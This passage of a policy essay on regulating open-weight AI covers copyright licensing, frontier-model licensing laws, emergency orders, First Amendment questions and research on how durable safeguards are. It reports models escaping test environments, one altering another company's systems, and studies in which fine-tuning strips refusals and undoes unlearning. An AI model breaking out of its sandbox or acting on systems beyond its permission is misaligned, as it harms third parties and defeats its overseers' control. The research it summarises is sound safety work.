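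Destroying a model could also be out of proportion to the infringement. The Suno case concerned five complete songs and one refrain, in a model trained on millions of recordings. A court may prefer to award damages and require the developer to leave the works out of its next model. Both open and closed developers can comply with such an order.

### Proposals for paid licences

Rightsholders can earn money from a licence without suing. Many large publishers and libraries have negotiated individual deals, mostly with closed providers. In June 2026 Getty announced an agreement that lets OpenAI display its pictures (Gould, 2026, *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*). Such an agreement can run for a few years, after which Getty can ask for a higher price or withdraw its pictures.

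If an open-weight model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on, the training licence must also cover everyone who later downloads, alters or shares the file. Ending the licence after three years would not recover the copies already downloaded. The developer therefore needs something close to a permanent worldwide licence, and the rightsholder will probably charge more for it than for a closed model's licence, or refuse.

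Individual deals also favour rightsholders with something scarce to sell. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, argues that Szpunar assumes in his opinion that press publishers can bargain with companies like Google, although no competition authority has found that they can. Collective licensing partly addresses this problem by letting one organisation negotiate for many owners. In 2024, GEMA proposed such a licence for AI music services, asking for 30% of their net income.

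In the United States, copyright owners who negotiate a price together may break antitrust law unless Congress protects them. The White House has suggested that Congress let owners negotiate collectively with AI providers, but developers would still be free to decline a licence and rely on fair use. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, does not deal with copyright, as Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC*.

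In December 2025 a committee of India's industry department proposed a compulsory scheme under which developers could train on any work they had accessed lawfully, and owners could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of their worldwide revenue from the resulting AI systems. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and a central body would collect the money and distribute it through organisations representing rightsholders. The department published the proposal as a working paper for public comment, and India would have to amend its copyright law to put it into effect.

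In early 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution calling for fair payment to rightsholders, including for past use, but it rejected a global licence that would let developers train on everything for a flat fee. It also wanted EU copyright law to apply to any generative model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it. The resolution is not binding, and only the European Commission can propose legislation.

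Levies are another option. European countries have long charged manufacturers and importers a levy on blank tapes, copying machines and storage devices, because rightsholders could not collect from each person who copied a record at home. Collecting societies distribute the proceeds. An academic proposal by the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben would charge providers of generative AI a similar levy, based on what their systems produce rather than on the works used in training.

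### Who would pay a royalty on revenue

Suppose a country charged a 2% royalty on developers' revenue from AI. A closed provider that earned $10 billion would pay $200 million, while a developer that gave its weights away and earned nothing from them would pay nothing, even if it had trained on the same books. An inference provider that earned $500 million by selling access to those weights would owe $10 million, but only if the law also applied to companies that run models. India's proposal is directed at developers, so it might miss such a company.

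A legislature could avoid this gap by charging whoever earns revenue from a model. Inference providers are businesses with customers and accounts, so a tax authority can usually find them. The providers would not have to know which books the developer used, because a compulsory licence could cover every book. The rule would also apply when an Indian company sold access to a Chinese model in India, even if the Chinese developer did not cooperate.

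The law would need to avoid charging royalties on the same revenue more than once. Suppose a software company buys $100 million of access from the inference provider and sells $150 million of products built on it. The provider would owe $2 million and the software company another $3 million. If the software company could deduct the $100 million it paid for access from its sales, it would owe only $1 million, and the two royalties would total 2% of the final sales.

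It is harder to decide how much revenue comes from AI. A company may include a model in an office package at no extra charge, or use it to choose advertisements. The law would need a rule for dividing the income, and large companies would have an incentive to attribute as little of it as possible to the model. This problem affects open and closed models equally.

A royalty on AI revenue misses internal use mainly when the model is open-weight. A bank that buys a closed service contributes to the royalty through the price. If it runs an open-weight model on its own servers to answer employees' questions, it may save millions but has no AI revenue to declare. Lawmakers could charge large organisations for internal use, but regulators would need a way to find out which models those organisations ran.

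If a fee were based on the amount of training data, an open developer would owe it before release. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, the fee for the first version of Apertus, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, would have been $15 million. A closed provider would have owed the same amount for a model trained on as much data, even if it earned $10 billion from that model. An exemption for public research would help projects like Apertus, but a legislature would have to decide whether it also covered a company that gave away its weights to attract customers to its paid services.

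A person who downloads a model and runs it at home would pay none of these charges. A levy on graphics cards could reach that person, as a levy on blank tapes once reached people who copied records, but gamers would pay it whether or not they used AI.

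## Licensing and pre-release review of frontier models

Copyright claims usually begin after a developer has trained a model, and often after other people have downloaded it. A licence or pre-release review applies earlier, while the developer still has the only copy. These rules concern frontier models, the most capable of their time. They can bind an open developer as firmly as a closed one if they cover open models and the developer is within the regulator's jurisdiction. Several American laws and bills cover open models, but the White House left open models out of its review scheme.

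### How a licence or review works

Suppose a country requires a licence for any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A developer whose model exceeds that threshold notifies the regulator and submits the model with the developer's test results. The regulator, or an evaluator it trusts, tests whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks. The regulator may approve the release, attach conditions or refuse. If the developer releases the model anyway, it pays a penalty.

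Many proposals leave out some of these steps. In a review without a licence, the government tests the model but cannot forbid its release. Under a disclosure law, the developer tests the model itself and publishes the results.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds templates for AI licensing in the way American agencies certify aircraft designs, approve drugs in stages and require nuclear plants to prevent accidents. Those agencies keep their power after approval. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can ground a whole fleet if a certified aircraft turns out to have a dangerous fault. A regulator could similarly suspend a closed model, but its approval of an open release is final in practice because nobody can recall the copies.

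An evaluator of an open model therefore has to allow for fine-tuning, as Tse and colleagues recommend, and also for techniques that nobody has invented yet. The regulator can also attach fewer useful conditions to an open model's approval. It could approve a closed model on condition that the developer checks customers' identities, but for an open model it can only require measures that the developer can finish before publication, such as retraining without hazardous data.

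### What the laws and bills cover

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It required developers to be able to shut these models down completely, which worried companies that published weights. The final text limited this duty to copies and derivatives under the developer's control, so a developer could have published a model's weights without breaching the duty.

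The clause on derivative models was more demanding. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Derivatives included versions that other people had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. An open-weight developer would therefore have had to expect strangers to remove the safeguards when judging the risk of release.

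For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that limit is close to the EU's threshold of one-third of the original training compute, above which a modifier is treated as a new provider. For smaller modifications, SB 1047 clearly made the original developer responsible for foreseeable changes, while the EU's guidelines leave the developer's responsibility uncertain.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a test based on cost and size could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous, and that the bill did not account for whether people used a model in high-risk settings.

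A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act is similar, but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that New York can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. Illinois' legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, that would also require independent audits.

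Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act exempts open-weight models. Publishing weights counts as deployment, because it makes the model available for others to use, copy and modify. But neither law requires government approval, so a developer that discloses a serious risk can still publish the model.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter federal rule in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, and it counts open-source release as deployment. A developer that deployed without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. A closed developer could stop the daily fine by switching the model off, but it is unclear whether an open developer could do so by deleting the official file, since other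 people's copies would continue to run.

Two more federal proposals followed in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a U.S. House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. In July, Obernolte developed its frontier provisions into a separate House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Both would require a transparency report by the time of release, and both give the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification". A company that had sold access to a model for months would therefore have to assess the risk again and publish a new report by the time it published the weights.

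| Measure | Trigger | What an open release would require | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | No unreasonable risk of critical harm, including from others' smaller modifications | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Transparency report | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Transparency report | Signed; takes effect January 2027 |
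| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Over 10^26 operations | Government testing | Introduced September 2025; not passed |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft | Over 10^26 operations and $50 million in annual revenue | Transparency report | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations | Transparency report; an emergency order could stop the release | Bill of July 2026; not passed |

A threshold of 10^26 operations excludes many open-weight models. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a thirtieth of that amount, according to the estimate given earlier. The European Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk, but the FRONTIER Act would only let officials raise its threshold, even if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power.

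The bill is also unclear about people who modify large open models. It adds the computing used in fine-tuning to the computing used in the original training run. A small company that downloaded a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations and fine-tuned it with little additional computing would therefore have a model above the threshold too. A court would have to interpret the definition of "frontier developer" to decide whether it covers the company, which would then have to publish its own risk report.

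Congress may also override the state laws. The June draft would block state rules on model development for three years. The FRONTIER Act would indefinitely block new state obligations on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk.

### The same developer under a revenue test and a compute test

Suppose a start-up uses investors' money to train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, then publishes the weights for free. Over the past three years it has spent $1.2 billion on AI development and earned $20 million.

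Under the Obernolte-Trahan draft, the start-up is not a frontier developer because its annual revenue is below $50 million, so it could publish the model without assessing catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act has no revenue test for its basic duties, so the start-up would have to publish its risk assessments by the time of release and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

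The FRONTIER Act uses revenue to decide which developers have further duties. A "large" developer is one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million in the same period. The start-up has spent enough but earned too little, so it would not need a published risk framework, an annual audit or a registration with the Commerce Department. If it began selling a hosted version and its three-year revenue rose to $60 million, it would need all three, even though the weights had not changed.

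Revenue tests are meant to spare small companies the cost of compliance. They work reasonably well for closed models, since a company with a very capable service will usually have many paying customers. An open developer can distribute an equally capable model worldwide and earn almost nothing from it, so it may fall below the threshold. This is less of a problem with Meta or Alibaba, because both federal proposals count affiliates' revenue.

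### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would not require developers to get approval for each release. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute to the incident in one of several ways, such as helping someone create a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

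An order issued before publication could keep the weights private, but one issued afterward would be much weaker. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the bill would extend an order to versions that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and to later models trained substantially on the original's outputs. Like an injunction, though, the order would not bind an unconnected company that had already downloaded the weights. It might bind a host that kept distributing them after learning of the order, because it would cover anyone who knowingly acted in concert with the developer.

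The bill would give developers more protection than Anthropic had when Commerce restricted Fable 5. The Secretary would have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too immediate. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days, and a final one within 90 unless the Secretary renewed it. Emergency orders would become the government's only lawful way to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still use export controls if they gave another reason, such as use by foreign military intelligence.

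Developers sometimes defend a release by saying that people can already get the same help elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model, so a developer could cite a textbook but not a rival's open-weight model. By contrast, the EU's code of practice relaxes security commitments for models less capable than one already available for download.

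### The White House framework

In early June, while Congress considered these bills, President Trump set up a voluntary review by signing an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). As Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The agencies were also to set the level at which a model became a "covered frontier model". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release.

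Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause stating that the order creates no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* reports that the administration had earlier considered a 90-day review. It also warns that companies may find it hard to refuse to take part in the voluntary framework, because declining could attract national security scrutiny and damage their reputations. Within two weeks of the order, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter that showed what such scrutiny could lead to.

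A White House official announced on 3 August that the voluntary AI safety tests were ready. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the announcement came days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Officials showed the framework to leading companies on 4 August but did not publish it.

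According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework defined a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. The framework also stated that nothing in it restricted open models after their release.

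The exemption was a policy choice, since an open developer could have followed these procedures until it released its model's weights. Officials told companies at the same meeting that they might add open models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before. Nvidia develops open-weight models and sells the chips that run them.

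Critics thought the exemption would help Chinese developers, who make many of the best open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, who expected it to boost them. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy replied that a scheme based on voluntary cooperation was never going to work for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. His point about Chinese models does not explain why the review should exempt American open models.

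By 13 August the administration was reportedly preparing to bring powerful open-weight models into the tests (PYMNTS, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*, 2026). It is unclear whether it did so, because the framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). A coalition of groups from the left and right had called for its publication. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. If the exemption has ended, a small open developer may not know what a review involves or whether its model is capable enough to need one.

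On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
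- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It commits the six companies to oversee their own work, and all of them except Anthropic have published model weights. An auditor could check how a company tested an open model before release, but the company's monitoring after release would cover only the copies it runs itself.

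According to Mascellino, the six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the accord leaves open whether its measures should eventually become law. For now, American developers of open models must follow state disclosure rules if they train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and those that signed the accord have made voluntary commitments. No federal law requires them to submit a model for testing.

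### Should publishing the weights exempt a model from testing?

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in Tech Policy Press that publishing an open model is a separate business decision and does not remove the developer's responsibility for the model's foreseeable risks. He opposes a ban on open models and credits them with increasing competition.

His main example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet because an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment, and then altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the August framework, the government could have reviewed a model like version 1.1 but not one like version 1.2, even though version 1.1 is the only one Meta could fix after release. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, also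 escaped from a test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems.

A common objection is that testing an open model is pointless because people can remove its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy himself describes an experiment in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI used a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Yoon told the model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and it answered.

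MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. This is only a partial answer, since a closed developer can inspect the fine-tuning data and close a suspicious account. The objection that safeguards can be removed is sound against a review that tests only whether the published version refuses dangerous requests, but not against one that measures what the model can do without its refusals. If experts found that the model without refusals gave accurate and useful help with making poliovirus, the regulator would learn this in time to stop publication. If its answers were wrong or no better than a textbook, removing the refusals would matter much less.

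Another objection is that a government could not enforce a ban on a model that failed its test. Tony Peng, an AI writer quoted by MacCarthy, argues that weights spread around the world within minutes and that a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans from using them. This argument is much more persuasive for foreign models than for domestic ones. If an American developer had to wait for a test result, the weights would not be public until the model passed.

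MacCarthy would require foreign models to comply with American safety rules to enter the US market, and would enforce this through the sites and cloud companies that distribute models. He accepts that some people would still get banned models, as some people get illegal guns, but expects ordinary companies to avoid them. He also wants the United States to seek cooperation with China, and thinks exempting open models from review gives up leverage. But a model that had not passed American tests could still circulate in any country that did not join the ban. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could implement a ban on open weights at all.

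Dries Buytaert's *Responsibility follows control* proposes separate duties for each party that handles a model. He would support blocking a release only in rare cases. He compares AI with cars, where manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers need a licence, and bars can lose their licences. Under that approach, a government could require tests of every frontier model and still allow most of them to be open. How often it refused would depend on where it set the limit for dangerous abilities, and neither a compute threshold nor a revenue threshold determines that limit.

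### Does the First Amendment protect publication?

The First Amendment sets a high bar for prior restraints. Whether that bar applies to licences for AI models depends partly on whether weights count as speech. If they do, a court may apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The law would be much easier to defend if weights are mainly a functional product, like a machine part.

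The case for treating weights as functional is that people do not use them to communicate with each other. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, contrasts them with source code, which programmers write and read to express ideas. Weights are mainly instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* similarly distinguishes weights from a model's algorithms, which the First Amendment probably protects.

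An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" themselves, because developers build them from human expression and the result is a model of expressive activity. It concludes that laws restricting them should face strict scrutiny, but accepts that governments may regulate AI systems if they are precise about what they are regulating.

In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) relies on the public's right to receive information from any source, and on developers' right to make editorial choices about training data, a model's aims and its guardrails. He therefore does not have to treat the model as a speaker. He takes the second right from *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about how social media companies select and arrange posts.

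Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* disputes the analogy between a model's output and a person's message. If ChatGPT says Paul was the best Beatle, everyone at OpenAI may disagree, so it is hard to say whose opinion the answer expresses. The essay still accepts that some laws about weights or outputs could be unconstitutional.

Barthold's argument is strongest against a law that dictates which opinions a model may express, and weaker against a test of whether a model can design a pathogen, because there the government is concerned with a physical danger. His argument also applies to closed models, since an order to switch off a chatbot stops its users from receiving information. Free speech is therefore a possible objection to licensing in general, and open developers can take it further if courts also protect the weights as speech.

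The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but the US government required him to get an export licence first. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that this requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because officials had too much discretion and applicants had no prompt access to a court. The full appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. The panel had also stressed that programmers read source code, so its reasoning is hard to apply to billions of numerical weights.

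A legislature can reduce the risk by assuming that weights may be speech, as Vagle recommends. The Supreme Court described the necessary safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. A censor must decide within a short, fixed time, obtain a prompt ruling from a court, and bear the burden of proving that it may suppress the film.

The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would only partly meet these standards. They have fixed time limits, and the Secretary would have to justify a provisional order with evidence at a hearing. But the Commerce Department would run that hearing, and the developer could not challenge the order in court until the Secretary made it final, except by claiming that the law was unconstitutional. An order could stop a developer from publishing its weights for up to 45 days before a judge considered the evidence.

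Requiring a developer to test a model and publish the results raises a smaller problem, because the developer remains free to release the model, though it may object that the law compels it to speak. A voluntary review formally avoids both problems, but the claim that it is voluntary weakens if the government threatens companies that decline.

### Tiered release

A regulator could let a developer share a model with only some people, instead of approving or refusing its full release. Özcan and colleagues propose basing a model's degree of openness on how much evidence there is that it is safe. They would leave most models fully open. If a frontier model exceeded a risk threshold but was valuable for science, the developer would let only vetted researchers download it, much as UK Biobank restricts access to its medical data. Other people could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment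 that does not reveal the weights.

Under this scheme, government AI safety institutes would develop common thresholds and tests. A developer would make a "safety case", a structured argument linking specific safety claims to evidence. Özcan and colleagues want common standards because companies currently make these decisions alone. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed Claude Opus 4 as potentially posing a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek meanwhile published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. These benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, and no shared test existed that could have shown whether R1 was as dangerous as Opus 4.

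A tiered system would also need a way to move a model toward wider release. A developer might begin by giving a model to vetted researchers and publish the weights once they had found no serious danger, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. The regulator could halt the process at any stage before the weights were published. Some models might never qualify for full release, which Özcan and colleagues accept as a possible result of taking the risks seriously. A model restricted to approved researchers would also lose the EU's open-source exemption.

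Vetting researchers cannot fully protect weights that leave the developer's machines. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. A regulator that allows many researchers to download a dangerous model has to trust every one of them to keep it secure. A sandbox avoids this risk because researchers don't download the weights, but they then depend on the developer's continued permission, as with a closed model.

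## Which safeguards last after the weights are published

A regulator reviewing an open-weight model has to judge it by the safeguards that will still work after the weights are published. Casper and colleagues surveyed the technical options and conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They therefore expect safeguards to make harmful changes harder but not impossible. The table sorts the main safeguards by what happens to them after publication.

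| Safeguard | After publication |
|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Work only on services whose operators keep them |
| Misuse monitoring, identity checks, account bans | Work only on services whose operators carry them out |
| Patches and withdrawal | Reach the developer's own copies and people who choose to update |
| Trained refusals | Travel with the file, but cost little to remove |
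| Removal of knowledge after training | Travels with the file, but outside testers usually undo it quickly |
| Knowledge kept out during training | Travels with the file and lasts longest, though the right data can restore it |

Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, as Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia do with their separate safety models. These filters help a business that wants a safer product, but anyone else can leave them out. An open developer could easily obey a law that required it to supply a filter, but the filter would do little to stop someone who intends harm.

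### Altered models in circulation

To test how well the refusals in gpt-oss would hold up against an expert, OpenAI trained a private version of the model to comply with unsafe requests. This version refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

Most people who want a model without its safeguards can download one that someone else has altered. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of altered copies of gpt-oss appeared after its release. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked 3,471 original repositories of models without their safeguards and 8,164 redistributions. It also cites an earlier study by Sokhansanj of 8,608 such models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The most prolific 5% of producers made 60%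 of those models.

Some of the clearest evidence of harm concerns images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Counts of altered text models are harder to interpret because they measure how many models are available, not how many people use them to cause harm. Trained refusals still stop someone who downloads the official version and asks it a dangerous question, but they do little to stop someone who looks for an altered copy.

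Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. This tends to fail, and earlier research suggests the reason is that fine-tuning usually makes shallow changes and leaves the underlying ability in place. Outside testers have generally reversed unlearning within several hundred steps of further training, where a step is one adjustment of the weights to a small batch of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

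### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Preventing a model from learning something leaves no hidden ability to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on biology. It used "proxy" knowledge instead of actual weapons instructions, such as facts about virology and laboratory techniques, which are harmless in themselves but related to what someone making a biological weapon would need.

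The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model received all the data. For another, software removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialised words. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. For a third model, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and kept the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 5%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

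The unfiltered model answered about half of the questions correctly on a public multiple-choice test of proxy knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on that test, so the team also used a stricter version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the stricter version. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on general knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

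O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on text about the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards the team added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles quickly undid those other safeguards but not the filtering. Many businesses fine-tune models for ordinary purposes and could remove the weaker safeguards by accident.

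Ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, but they expect the data to be the larger obstacle. The public test and its accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues leave open how good the data would have to be.

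Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the team included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards worked when the team both trained a model further and supplied it with documents.

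It is unclear how much this weakness matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the documents could read them without a model. Casper and colleagues reply that human experts search and interpret the literature better than beginners do, so a model with expert knowledge may also get more from the same documents. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

### Why filtering did less for gpt-oss

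OpenAI also filtered the training data of gpt-oss, with less effect. It reused GPT-4o's filters for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

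The two experiments tested different things. Halving a dataset leaves many examples to learn from, whereas O'Brien's team tried to remove a subject entirely. The team could also compare models that differed only in their data, while gpt-oss and o4-mini differed in other ways too. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of filtering matter a lot, and complain that developers rarely disclose how much they removed. A regulator therefore learns little from a developer's statement that it filtered its data.

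Filtering seems to work best on a whole field of science, whose facts are precise and come from a small share of documents. It works less well on tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests, which require no specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs some familiarity with bad behaviour to avoid it. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has failed on some very narrow scientific topics.

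Hacking is a harder case for filtering training data because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge. A model that had learned nothing about exploiting software flaws might also be worse at finding and fixing them. A legal duty to filter would therefore suit biological weapons better than cyberattacks.

### What later experiments found

Several teams have since tried to make filtering more precise or more durable. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth.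 The token-filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions than an unfiltered one.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. A model with about one billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

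Another approach concentrates the unwanted knowledge in parameters that the developer can delete before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that restoring the knowledge took as many steps of further training after this deletion as after strict data filtering.

The results for specialised biological models are less encouraging. These models learn from protein or genetic sequences, and developers usually publish their weights. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to three billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but predicted other proteins about as well as before. Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model. A shortage of data might protect a language model, but it offers little protection here because most of the relevant sequences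 are public. The team suggests controlling access to the models or to the most sensitive data.

A regulator also cannot tell how durable a safeguard is just by asking a model questions. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) compared two versions of O'Brien's filtered model that behaved identically at first. After the same further training, their accuracy on the biology test differed by 8.7 percentage points. An evaluator would have to train the model further to find out how quickly it relearns the filtered material.

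The evidence conflicts on whether safeguards last longer in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less further training to recover, as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for protein models. All of these experiments used models with fewer than seven billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek's R1.

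### Testing what an adversary could make

In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss for further safety tests. Before releasing the model, it ran the kind of test that Tse and colleagues recommend, altering the model as an adversary might. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an adversary could raise the larger model to what the company calls "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means giving beginners meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

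Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it to perform well on biology tasks using a web browser and on hacking exercises. They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High level.

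- In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests, by one point, and did worse on the rest.
- On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than an open DeepSeek model with a browser.
- In cybersecurity, it scored below o3, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level. The company also found that another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most biology tests. OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights in August 2025. These findings are weak evidence about the much stronger open models that developers have released since.

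Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with existing open models. If each developer shows only that its model is slightly better than the last, models could become dangerous over a series of releases without any single release appearing to matter. A regulator would avoid this by setting a fixed limit. The team also lacked the resources to alter the competing models in the same way, so it probably underestimated what those models could do.

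The evaluation organisation METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI considered only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. The review gave OpenAI useful outside criticism, but METR did not decide whether the company could release the model.

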